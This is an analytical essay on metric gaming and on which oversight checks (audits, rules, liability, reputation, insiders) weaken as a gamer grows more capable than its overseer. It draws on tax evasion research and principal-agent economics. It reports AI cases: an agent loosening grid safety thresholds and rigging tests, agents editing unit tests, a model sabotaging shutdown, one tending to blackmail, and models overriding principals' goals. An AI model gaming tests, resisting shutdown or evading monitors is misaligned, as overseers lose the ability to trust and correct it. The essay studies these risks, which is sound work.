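# Which checks on metric gaming weaken as the gamer becomes more capable than the overseer

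## Metric gaming, the checks on it, and what a capability gap is

Metric gaming means raising a measured score, or lowering a measured liability, without delivering what the measure stands for. It can occur wherever one party judges another by numbers. In the early 2000s, for example, the British government set a target for general practitioners in England to see their patients within 48 hours. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that in many cases local health trusts refused to book any appointment more than 48 hours ahead. This let them meet the target, but patients who wanted an appointment for the following week could not get one.

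The gamer is the person, firm or AI system that is judged by the measure and exploits it. The overseer is whoever sets the measure, inspects the gamer or imposes consequences. A check is an institutional arrangement that limits gaming or the harm it does, such as audits, laws, lawsuits, damage to reputation and potential whistleblowers. Some checks may work only if the overseer is roughly as capable as the gamer.

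### A firm cuts its tax bill

Suppose a firm wants to pay less tax. The metric is the amount it owes under the tax code, and this amount stands in for what the legislature meant such a firm to pay.

The firm could buy new machinery and claim the relief for capital investment. The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), regards this as legitimate planning, and its internal manual *Avoidance Handling Process* gives it as an example of using a relief as Parliament intended. This is honest improvement because the firm's bill falls but the state gets the investment it was paying for.

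Or the firm could buy a building through a complicated series of partnerships and resales whose only purpose is to eliminate the stamp duty (the tax on property purchases). This is metric gaming, and tax lawyers call it avoidance. Tax Policy Associates (2024), a British group that writes on tax, says the term conventionally means using loopholes to save tax in a way that Parliament did not intend. One buyer tried roughly this to save £2.6 million on a building in Regent Street in London, and according to Tax Policy Associates, the Court of Appeal rejected the scheme in about two pages.

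The firm could also leave half its sales out of the accounts, which is fraud, or evasion in tax terms. The definition of gaming, read literally, covers this, but the method differs. Lying doesn't depend on a flaw in the measure, so better drafting of the tax code would not stop it. The buyer in Regent Street, by contrast, could describe every transaction truthfully and still hope to pay nothing.

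Whether a tax scheme is gaming is a separate question from whether it is lawful. HMRC's *No safe havens 2019* (2019) describes avoidance as keeping to the letter of the law but not its spirit, and adds that most schemes do not work. A scheme that survives in court is lawful avoidance, but it is still gaming because the measured liability differs from the intended one. Tax planning is also lawful but is not gaming.

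Real cases combine these. China offered substantial tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that reported research rose significantly, and estimated that 24.2 percent of it was relabelled spending on other things. A VoxEU column on the study calls the relabelling misreporting, which puts it close to fraud. An overseer who sees only the reported total cannot tell how much of it is real research and how much is relabelled. Bevan and Hood make the same point about hospitals. When the figures show that a hospital has met its targets, controllers who do not know what sort of managers they face cannot tell whether all is well, the hospital has neglected what isn't measured, it has met the targets without serving their purpose, or it has doctored the data.

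Evidence about fraud is therefore still relevant to gaming, since the same auditors, courts and employees guard against both. It has to be applied with some care because, unlike a fraudster, a gamer may have no lie to hide.

### Why the strength of the gamer might matter

Goodhart's law describes the general problem that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy, and the popular wording to Strathern in 1997.

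Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. Selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Pushing a measure to extreme values can reach a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The overseer's intervention can break the link between measure and goal. An agent with different goals can also break that link, which is what happens in gaming. They add that all four effects depend on how much power goes into optimizing the measure.

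More optimization does not always harm the goal, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimizing a measure can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal (how common very large discrepancies are). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimization remains useful.

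One argument for AI catastrophe holds that harm is the normal outcome for a strong enough system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. A designer gives an agent a fixed proxy for the designer's true preferences over outcomes. The agent knows its environment and picks whatever policy scores best on the proxy. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger at a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

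"Catastrophic" has a definition here. It means doing worse than a threshold that lies somewhere between two baselines: the result of a policy chosen in ignorance (useless but harmless) and the much lower result of expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective. The main theorem then gives a floor on I, the number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

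I ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. D measures the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the safety threshold and the lower baseline, and it grows as that baseline approaches zero.

How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With the threshold at 0.5, the lower baseline at 0.001 and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the floor is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe contingency plan would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, an assumption they relax only for a special case. They grant that most known examples of reward hacking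 (the machine-learning term for this kind of gaming) have been benign. In their model, a sufficiently constrained agent even does better than the harmless baseline, while an unconstrained agent causes disaster.

Nobody in this model audits the agent, sues it or works for it. The model could include an auditor only as part of the environment, which the agent already knows.

That omission leaves room for the reply that human societies have so far contained the many skilled organizations that chase imperfect measures. Katja Grace makes this reply in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by rewriting the argument for catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that diverge from human ones, and they can do things vastly beyond any individual. They cause real problems, but people mostly keep those problems under control. If someone answers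 that corporations consist of humans, or are not smart enough to be dangerous, Grace says the original argument has to mention those differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

The reply is only as good as the checks behind it. If tax offices, courts and indiscreet employees would also contain a gamer far more skilled than any corporation, the reply carries over to AI. If they succeed only because the tax inspector and the tax adviser are about equally clever, it does not. (Whether a more skilled agent has to be harder to control in the first place is itself in dispute.)

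The adversarial case is also no longer hypothetical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to manipulate their measure. By 2026, Marklund and colleagues could cite reports of agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

### The capability gap

The capability gap is how much better the gamer is than the overseer at finding, carrying out and concealing strategies when both have equal information, budget and force. Without that condition, almost any advantage would count as capability, even though several common advantages have quite different remedies.

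An information advantage is the easiest thing to mistake for a capability gap. Every firm knows its own books better than the tax office does, even if its managers are less capable than the inspectors. The remedy is disclosure by the firm or third-party reporting, in which someone other than the gamer, such as an employer or a bank, sends information to the overseer. If an inspector understands the scheme as soon as they see the file, they lacked information rather than ability.

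More money closes a budget gap. The British government's 2025 spending review funded 5,500 additional compliance staff at HMRC, the tax authority, according to HMRC's *Tax gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). The new staff let HMRC open more cases, but they may be no better than their colleagues at understanding a hard one.

Speed and numbers are trickier, since a large enough crowd of average people can find things that one average person misses. But greater numbers do not, in general, amount to greater capability. In Grace's example from mathematics, if several people can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, then society as a whole cannot solve a ten either. The first system that can solve a ten is only slightly better than the best human, but it is already better than all humans together.

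Force is the power to coerce, or to resist coercion. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues, against Grace, that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so corporations are the wrong test of whether humanity can contain its own creations. The objection is fair, but much of what sets a government apart is force. A government can ignore a judgment or replace the judge without having to outwit anyone.

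Suppose a taxpayer has advisers of the same ability as the tax office's, but ten times the staff. It can run ten schemes for every one the office has time to examine, surround each with excessive paperwork, and get away with a great deal. Under the definition, this is still not a capability gap, because the advantage disappears once the two sides have equal budgets. The office can hire more staff, or it can examine a random tenth of the schemes and raise the penalties. There is a capability gap if a taxpayer with a single adviser produces a transaction that nobody at the tax office can follow, even with the complete file and a year to read it. The office is not short of staff in this case, and hiring more people of the same ability does not help.

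An AI system may well have all of these advantages at once, and it may use one to gain another, for instance by using skill to earn money. Grace doubts that this conversion is as reliable as arguments for catastrophe suppose. Money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness also bring power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should win out over them in the end. Holding the other advantages equal is a way to see what skill does by itself, not a prediction that they will stay equal.

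### What a check needs in order to work

Tax Policy Associates' warning to would-be avoiders is that if HMRC finds out, it will challenge the scheme and will almost always win, and the taxpayer will then owe the tax, interest and potentially a penalty of up to 100 percent. Everything after the "if" can be true and the avoider may still come out ahead. A check that works by punishing needs up to five things:

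1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone understands what the gamer did.
3. Someone can attribute it to the gamer.
4. Someone can impose a sanction.
5. The gamer minds the sanction.

The firm's scheme for avoiding stamp duty may sit unread in a long tax return, or an inspector may read it and mistake it for an ordinary purchase. The group may have forty subsidiaries, and nobody may be sure which one owes the money. The subsidiary that owes it may have no assets, or its owners may not care because they are about to dissolve it.

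The probabilities of the conditions multiply, so one low probability is enough to make the deterrent fail. If the first four have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 (invented figures), the firm faces a sanction about 52 percent of the time. If it saves £100 by gaming and pays back £200 when sanctioned, it loses slightly on average. If the gamer becomes so ingenious that inspectors understand the scheme only one time in ten, the chance of a sanction drops to about 6 percent. The firm then keeps, on average, about £87 of every £100, although the penalty, the courts and the number of inspectors have not changed.

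The gamer may also need other people's help, which is a condition outside this chain. A scheme that requires a lawyer, two accountants and a finance director gives four people the chance to refuse or tell someone before any overseer notices.

A check is gap-sensitive if it constrains the gamer less as the capability gap widens, because a condition it relies on becomes harder to meet. The conditions most likely to become harder to meet are that the overseer notices the gaming, understands it and attributes it to the gamer, since capability here includes skill at concealment. The overseer's ability to impose a sanction seems to depend more on law and force, though a skilled gamer may move its assets out of reach beforehand. Whether the gamer minds the sanction depends on its motives. Bevan and Hood expect the extent of gaming to depend on both motive and opportunity, and a wider capability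 gap in itself increases only the opportunity.

### A sorting to test

From this follows a hypothesis about which checks fail first. The table sets it out.

| Check | What it is | What it mainly relies on | Proposed effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An inspection of the gamer's records or conduct by the overseer to find gaming | Noticing and understanding | Erodes |
| Rules written in advance | Legal commands whose content is fixed before the conduct they govern | Foreseeing the strategy | Erodes |
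| Liability | A duty to pay for harm; under strict liability, whether or not anyone shows fault | Noticing the harm, attribution, ability to collect | Lasts |
| Reputation | The loss of future dealings with people who have learned of the gaming | Noticing, attribution, minding the loss | Lasts |
| Dependence on insiders | The gamer's need for people whose work teaches them enough to expose it | The need for help | Lasts |

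An auditor has to understand what the gamer did, and a rule-writer has to anticipate it, so both compete with the gamer at the gamer's own skill. A court that applies strict liability doesn't have to understand the scheme, because it needs only a harm and someone to hold liable. Customers can leave without understanding the scheme, and an insider already knows about it.

The table also shows where the hypothesis is vulnerable. Liability and reputation both require someone to notice the harm and attribute it to the gamer, and a capable enough gamer may hide the harm as well as the method. Dependence on insiders is a check only while the gamer has insiders, and an AI system may need none. The hypothesis also doesn't classify standards, which are legal commands such as "no transaction without economic substance" whose content an adjudicator fills in after the conduct. With a standard, the legislature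 doesn't have to foresee the scheme, but a judge still has to understand it.

A check still binds if there is less gaming than there would be without it, even if some gaming remains. HMRC estimates that the British tax gap, the share of tax due that goes unpaid, was 6.4 percent in 2024-25, and that a further £48 billion would have gone unpaid that year without its intervention. ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* reports that the largest component of the gap, at 35 percent, is failure to take reasonable care, so the tax gap is a poor measure of gaming. The £48 billion comes closer to measuring how much the check binds, though it is HMRC's estimate of its own effectiveness. A gap-sensitive check can keep binding for a long time if it starts out strong or weakens slowly.

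## Does a more skilled agent have to be harder to control?

Economists have some reason to doubt the proposed sorting's assumption that a more skilled agent is harder to control. They study control as the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do something, and the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. For example, shareholders rely on chief executives, and clients rely on lawyers. The overseer is roughly a principal and the gamer an agent.

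In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson draws on this work to argue that skill alone does not make agents hard to control. He was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a slow catastrophe consisting largely of metric gaming. In Christiano's account, machine learning makes it ever easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, so society gets more of what it measures at the expense of what it wants. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints while leaving people with a false sense of security. Eventually some AI systems seek influence and game any standard people apply to them, and humans lose control.

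### Hanson's argument

Hanson reads this as a claim about agency rent and agency failure. Agency rent is the extra an agent can earn because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything the agent knows and does. Agency failure is the shortfall in what the principal gets. He finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the work. To use invented figures, if an agent who produces £100 of value wastes or pockets £10 of it, a better agent who produces £1,000 might waste or pocket £100. The principal is still far better off with the second agent. As Hanson understands it, Christiano's catastrophe requires the losses to outgrow the gains until the principal is worse off than before. Hanson knows of no support for this in the literature.

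Economists have found many factors that make agency problems worse. Hanson's list includes information and actions that the agent can hide from the principal and from other agents, noisy information about results, and a loose connection between effort and results. Agency problems are also worse when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, when few others could do the agent's job, when the principal can threaten more extreme outcomes, and when agents can easily coordinate. Greater intelligence is not on the list, and economists probably didn't overlook it, because their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly in every situation. Those models usually produce modest rents and modest failures.

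A toy model shows how this can happen. The owner of a wholesale business hires a manager and can see the year's sales but not how hard the manager works. Good sales are worth £100 to the owner and bad sales nothing. The chance of good sales is 80 percent if the manager works hard and 40 percent if the manager coasts, and hard work costs the manager the equivalent of £10. The owner offers a bonus for good sales, on top of a basic salary that we can leave aside.

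The smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile is £25. With it, a hard-working manager expects £20 minus £10 for the effort, and a coasting manager also expects £10. We assume the manager works hard when the two are equal. The owner then expects 0.8 × (£100 − £25) = £60, compared with £40 from a manager who has no bonus and coasts. If the owner could see the effort, they could pay £10 for it directly and keep £70. Being unable to see it therefore costs the owner £10, which the manager gets as rent. A more skilled manager would not cost the owner more, because there are only two options and this manager already chooses whichever is better for them.

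Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or when all the available advisers become more capable. He finds it even less obvious that the child does as badly as possible when the advisers are as clever as possible, and he suspects the opposite.

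I think most people would agree about the child, but the child has the help of other advisers, who can follow what the first one is doing and would like the job. If all the advisers become more capable together, they can still expose each other. If one becomes far more capable than the rest, the child loses that protection, because the rivals no longer understand what that adviser is doing and could not do the job as well. Both of these conditions are on Hanson's list.

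He grants that something about the relation between humans and AI might be special, but argues that those who say so bear the burden of proof. He doesn't claim to have proved that AI agents will be manageable.

### Actions the principal has never thought of

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that, after searching extensively and consulting several contract theorists, they had found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. The agents in Hanson's literature may be perfectly rational, but the principals usually are too. When economists limit rationality, they tend to limit both sides equally or make the principal more capable, as when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes.

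The models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The owner in the toy model can't see whether the manager works hard or coasts, but knows that these are the only two options and designs the bonus accordingly. A principal is unaware of an action if they have never thought of it. If they have considered the action and dismissed it as unlikely, they are still aware of it.

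Suppose the manager can also privately promise customers that they may return everything in the new year. This guarantees good sales figures and costs the manager only £2 of effort. The goods then come back, so the owner earns nothing from them and loses £60 on transport and spoiled stock. With the £25 bonus in place, the three actions compare as follows.

| Manager's action | Manager's expected gain | Owner's expected result |
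|---|---|---|
| Work hard | £10 | £60 |
| Coast | £10 | £30 |
| Sell with a secret right of return | £23 | −£85 |

The manager makes the secret promises, and the owner loses £85 because they hadn't thought of this third action. The owner's contract was the best possible one for the two actions they knew about. With no bonus at all, the owner would have expected to make £40. An owner who knew about the promises could have dropped the bonus, or paid it only after the deadline for returns.

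Carlier and Davidson describe an economic model of a similar situation, in which an employer doesn't know that a worker can inflate short-run performance at the expense of the employer's future profits. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives a more drastic example, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans and it develops a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

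Carlier and Davidson expect a more intelligent AI to think of more actions, including some that nobody anticipated. A less intelligent manager might never have thought of the secret promises, and the £25 bonus could have worked well for years. The toy model doesn't represent intelligence, but a more intelligent manager is more likely to find the third row of the table.

They doubt, however, that we can learn much about AI from models of unawareness. These models assume that a harmful action exists and that the principal has missed it, and the bad result follows almost immediately. The real uncertainty is whether the principal will miss one. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks that simple terms in the system's objective would rule out the harmful actions, but no agency model can show whether those terms cover all of them.

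Hanson replied that real employment is presumably full of unawareness, and that economists build agency models to explain real employment. If models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have had every reason to add it. So anyone who worries about unawareness in AI must either claim that it will be very different in type or scale from the ordinary kind, or build the missing models. He also rejected the argument that agency models are useless because their conclusions are obvious, since the same is true of supply and demand. He said that the complaint that results depend on assumptions could be made against any theory in any field.

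Carlier and Davidson conceded that the catastrophes they had in mind involve unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary cases, and they counted this departure from past experience against those scenarios. But they thought such unawareness followed fairly naturally from assuming a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

Hanson's argument seems right to me for small gaps in capability. People have always hired specialists who know tricks that they don't, and have usually gained from it. Hardly anyone has modelled very large gaps, so the literature offers little reassurance about them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) separates the two cases. It applies its framework for judging authority first to existing institutions, where the difference in capability is bounded, and then to a hypothetical superintelligent authority, where it is radical. Hanson's monarch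 belongs with the existing institutions, because the child will be an adult in six years and can ask another adult in the meantime.

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, objected to a different assumption, that someone can enforce the contract. Most agency models assume that the legal system enforces any lawful agreement perfectly, and Armstrong argued that existing institutions might not be able to do this with advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the assumption fails if AI systems become too powerful to punish, but found it plausible if the systems are about as smart as humans or if other powerful AI systems help with enforcement. They added that people would promptly stop using AI systems if contracts with those systems could not be enforced. This last point seems weak, because the owner of the wholesale business has no reason to stop until the goods come back.

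Armstrong's objection is partly about force rather than skill. But enforcement also depends on proving the breach, and a skilled agent can make that harder.

Christiano said that his scenario needs no unusual agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones, accumulate them, and end up with more influence over the future than humans have. Agency theory covers what an agent takes while doing the job, not what the agent later does with it. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if a worker spends their wages on a gun and shoots their employer, the shooting is not an agency rent. This distinction removes most of the conflict between the scenario and the economics, but it also means that agency theory can't be used to judge whether the scenario's later stages are plausible.

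### Remedies designed for people

Economists' remedies for controlling agents may not suit AI, even if their theory of agents is right. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt divides these remedies into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and argues that all three may fail.

Incentives work on people because people want money and fear losing it. An AI agent pursues the goals its training or programming gave it, which may not include money. Developers might be able to make it care about its own resources, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Enforcement has the same problem, because a fine, a prison sentence or a bad reputation deters only an agent that cares about it. The principal can also dismiss the agent, but shutting down an AI system may be expensive if a business depends on it, and the system may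 resist.

Monitoring fails for other reasons. AI agents may work at a speed and scale that make them costly to follow. They may do jobs whose quality is hard to judge, such as running an online shop, and take actions people find unintuitive. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of having humans monitor systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they might fail in the same ways.

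Only some of these problems depend on skill. A system that doesn't care about money will ignore a fine however skilled it is. Enough monitors could offset an agent's advantages in speed and scale. Kolt also says that AI agents often cause trouble through incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy, and more skill reduces this problem. But as an agent becomes more skilled, it gets harder to understand and judge what it did.

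Kolt's notes also include some replies. Lawrence Solum observed that punishing a corporation raises similar problems, since it isn't a natural person either. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that the companies that produce AI may care a great deal about their reputations and could train their systems accordingly. A penalty that means nothing to the AI may therefore still work through its maker, if the maker can control the AI.

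Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, give reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Most people dislike work, but developers could in principle design an AI agent that has no wish to shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. In the toy model, the manager's £10 of rent would disappear. But a reward, like a contract, cannot cover every case, so nobody can be sure what an AI system is really optimizing. They add that AI agents might find ways to cheat that humans cannot detect. They also cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down.

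In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tested specifically for agency problems by giving two OpenAI models a simple online shopping task in which the model's principal had particular objectives. Both models overrode those objectives. The older one, GPT-3.5, responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while the more capable GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Two models, both now long out of date, are too few to show a trend, but in this case the more capable agent was not simply the more opportunistic one.

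### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether a capable AI must also be uncontrollable. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to replace the "slippery" concept of intelligence with two concepts, capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's environment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in their essay that contrasts two views. In one, more capable models more or less inevitably become more powerful, and the problem is how to keep control of them. In the view they prefer, capability doesn't automatically bring power, and safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

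In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that are mostly familiar from other fields of engineering. These include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. They also include least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

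These safeguards demand quite different things from the overseer. If every customer knows that only the owner can agree to returns, the manager's secret promises are worthless, and the owner doesn't have to have thought of the scheme. Least privilege thus works on the hidden third row of the table by removing actions in bulk. An auditor, by contrast, has to recognize the scheme in the records. Formal verification proves only what someone thought to specify. A circuit breaker doesn't need to understand the agent's plan, but it does need a reading the agent can't falsify and a limit the agent can't move. (The power-grid agent in Marklund and colleagues' example simply loosened the threshold.)

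Economists have studied how a principal should restrict an agent's choices, but Carlier and Davidson point out that this work assumes the restrictions will hold. Whether they would hold for an AI that looks for ways around them is a technical question.

A more capable agent may not have to be more powerful, but that helps only if people choose to limit what it is allowed to do. Businesses have a reason to give up least privilege voluntarily, because an agent that can sign contracts and spend money without asking is more useful to them than one that can't. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to speed up adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and calls Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of an easily controlled tool "deeply wrong", although its author thinks their policy conclusions may be correct. In a 2026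 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan defend ordinary measures to make society more resilient, but acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in them.

### How skill affects the items on Hanson's list

Skill can affect the factors on Hanson's list even though it isn't one of them. A more skilled agent can hide more of what it does and do things the principal doesn't know to look for. If it is much better than everyone else, few others can replace it or check its work. It may also be better at coordinating with other agents.

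Greater skill can also make an agent easier to control. When a skilled agent is trying to do the job, its results are more reliable, so a bad result is a clearer sign that something is wrong. AI systems are easy to copy, and Carlier and Davidson note that competition between them could keep the agents' rents down, provided that the copies really compete. Skill has no obvious effect on how impatient or risk-averse the principal is.

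Asking whether AI is outgrowing human control in general is therefore not very informative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this question as a difference, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI at time t and C_control(t) is society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. The formula is only schematic, and the paper cautions that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Interrupting a system may take much less ability than understanding it, and a single number for control hides that difference.

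Each check therefore has to be examined separately. The owner of the wholesale business could have an auditor read the sales ledger, postpone the manager's bonus until the deadline for returns, or rely on a warehouse clerk to mention that the lorries are coming back full. The more ingenious the manager, the more likely the auditor is to miss the scheme. Postponing the bonus still works as long as the losses appear before the owner pays it, and the clerk could still expose the scheme as long as the business needs a clerk.

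## Audits and the evaders they miss

To catch gaming, an auditor has to select the right case, look in the right place and recognize what they see. An auditor looking into the wholesale manager's secret promises could fail at any of these steps. They might visit a different branch. At the right branch, they might read only the sales ledger, although the evidence is in January's delivery records. Or they might read the delivery records and blame the returned goods on a bad month.

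A gamer's skill threatens some parts of an audit more than others. If the overseer selects cases at random, even a skilled gamer can't influence the choice, but if the overseer uses a scoring formula, a gamer who can guess it can try to look ordinary. Looking in the right place becomes harder when the gamer has more hiding places than the auditor has time to search. Skill matters most directly when the auditor has to recognize the gaming, because a good enough disguise works even on an auditor who is looking straight at it.

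The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) provides an unusually good test. It audits a large random sample of taxpayers, so poor selection can't explain what its auditors miss. Later events also revealed what some of those taxpayers had been hiding.

### What the random audits found

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) uses 105,167 random audits of individual tax returns for 2006 to 2013. The sample includes 12,003 people in the top 1 percent by income, because the IRS over-samples high earners. The study counts honest mistakes as evasion, and relies on the auditor's judgment where the law is unclear.

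The auditors found that people had failed to report about 4 to 5 percent of their true income across most of the population, but only 0.6 percent in the top 0.01 percent. The very rich may have reported their income more honestly, or the auditors may have missed more of their evasion.

The IRS's other audits point to the second explanation. Between 2007 and 2013 it audited about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent every year, mostly because it suspected a problem, and its auditors recommended an extra $967 million in tax per year. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded 1.2 percent of the tax it owed, while the random audits implied less than 0.05 percent. Few people in the random sample are this rich, so chance could explain the difference. But if the targeted audits caught only half of the group's evasion, which is still a generous assumption, the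 random audits should have shown about 2.4 percent, and Guyton and colleagues can confidently rule that out.

### Looking in the wrong place

A bank insider helped set off a US government crackdown on offshore tax evasion that began in 2008. Tens of thousands of Americans then disclosed foreign accounts, including some who had recently been through a random audit. The auditors had caught fewer than five of 187 such people who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011.

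This comparison is a little unfair to auditors, who did not specifically check for foreign accounts before tax year 2009. But after the checks began, they audited 41 people with US addresses and accounts in tax havens who had not yet come forward, and again caught fewer than five. They also caught fewer than five of 98 people who later joined a voluntary disclosure programme.

These samples are small, and they are biased because anyone an auditor had caught would have had nothing left to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole random sample, and found that auditors hardly ever detected an undeclared account. Yet nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent later appeared on the lists of people who came forward, and those lists cover only some of the evaders.

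Daniel Reck, who co-wrote the study, told LSE, his university at the time, that even excellent auditors have difficulty finding hidden offshore wealth. In 178 prosecutions that he and his co-authors reviewed, at least 78 percent of defendants held their assets through a shell company, a trust or a similar structure, and at least 35 percent used several intertwined structures.

A larger amount of missing income was in domestic partnerships and S corporations, which pay no corporate income tax. Their profits pass through to the owners, who report them on their own returns. S corporations are private companies that choose to be taxed this way. The bottom 90 percent of people get less than 5 percent of their income from these businesses, but the highest earners get about 45 percent.

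When auditors examined an owner's return, they seldom went on to audit the business, and they found under-reporting by the business itself for only 3.8 percent of owners. In a separate programme covering tax years 2003 and 2004, the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations directly and found that about 20 percent of net business income was missing. By the paper's comparison, this is five times what the individual audits detected. The methods were mostly ordinary, with excessive deductions accounting for 69 percent of the missing income and unreported sales for 26 percent. Owners needed no special skill to defeat the individual audits, because the auditors usually didn't examine the company's return.

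### Failing to recognize it

Audits of S corporations showed the same suspicious pattern among the richest owners. At large S corporations, auditors found about 15 percent of income missing for owners in most income groups, but only about 5 percent for owners in the top 0.1 percent. Those owners' companies may underreport less, but they may also be harder to audit, since thoroughly auditing a chain of car dealerships takes far more work than auditing one shop.

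Evidence on two tax schemes suggests that the auditors missed at least some evasion. In the first scheme, a business owner sets up an insurance company in a territory with no income tax. The business pays this company premiums and deducts them, although the money stays with the same owner. In the other scheme, a group of investors buys land, donates the right to develop it to a conservation charity, and deducts far more than that right is worth. In 2018 the average deduction was 4.9 times what the investors had put in.

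When the IRS ordered participants in both schemes to identify themselves, the forms showed that participation rose steeply with income, even within the top 1 percent. At the very top, almost all the owners using the insurance scheme owned large S corporations, a group in which random audits had found little evasion.

In both schemes, the deduction appears on the tax return, and the auditor has to realize that the insurance isn't really insurance or that the land isn't worth the stated price. Such deductions are much closer to metric gaming than a secret bank account is. Taxpayers can also dispute the auditor's findings, and people in the top 0.01 percent dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommend, a much larger share than ordinary taxpayers do.

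The IRS estimates how much under-reported income its auditors miss by using a method called detection-controlled estimation. The method compares auditors with one another, assumes that the best ones find everything, and calculates how much auditors would have found if all of them had been that good. This raises estimated under-reporting from about 4 percent of true income to 10.7 percent.

Guyton and colleagues object that even the best auditors find very little evasion in offshore accounts and complicated businesses. Comparing auditors can reveal evasion that only some of them detect, but not evasion that all of them miss. This problem would be severe for an overseer much less capable than the gamer. Its auditors might agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't show whether there was nothing to find or they had all missed it.

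### How much the audits missed

According to the random audits alone, the top 1 percent account for 11.4 percent of all unreported income. After adding estimates of offshore and business evasion, Guyton and colleagues put their share at between 20.7 and 44.2 percent, with a central figure of 33 percent. The correction is therefore between 9 and 33 percentage points. (These are shares of the income that people fail to report, and the top 1 percent's share of all income changes much less.)

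The range is wide because it rests on many assumptions. The paper's estimates of American wealth in tax havens in 2007 run from $750 billion to $1.5 trillion, and nobody has run random audits of partnerships since 1982. The low end of the range is the most informative here, because the top 1 percent's share still nearly doubles even when the S corporation audits are taken at face value, including the low rates for the richest owners.

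The overall total rises by only 11 to 29 percent, so the audits gave a reasonable estimate of how much income Americans hid. They were poor at showing who hid it, and were least accurate about the people with the best advisers.

### Why more audits can produce more concealment

Guyton and colleagues explain this pattern with a model. A taxpayer with true income y faces a tax rate τ and decides how much income, e, to leave off the return. They also decide whether to pay a fixed cost κ for concealment, such as a shell company. Let a equal 1 if they pay for it and 0 if they don't. The chance of detection is p(a), which is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor finds the evasion. It is lower with concealment. If the penalty rate is θ, the taxpayer ends up with one of two amounts:

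- undetected: (1 − τ)y + τe − κa
- detected: (1 − τ)y − θτe − κa

The taxpayer, who dislikes risk, chooses e and a to maximize expected utility. The cost κ is the same for everyone, so it matters less as income grows. As long as the rich want to hide more than a negligible share of their income, concealment is always worth the cost above some level of income.

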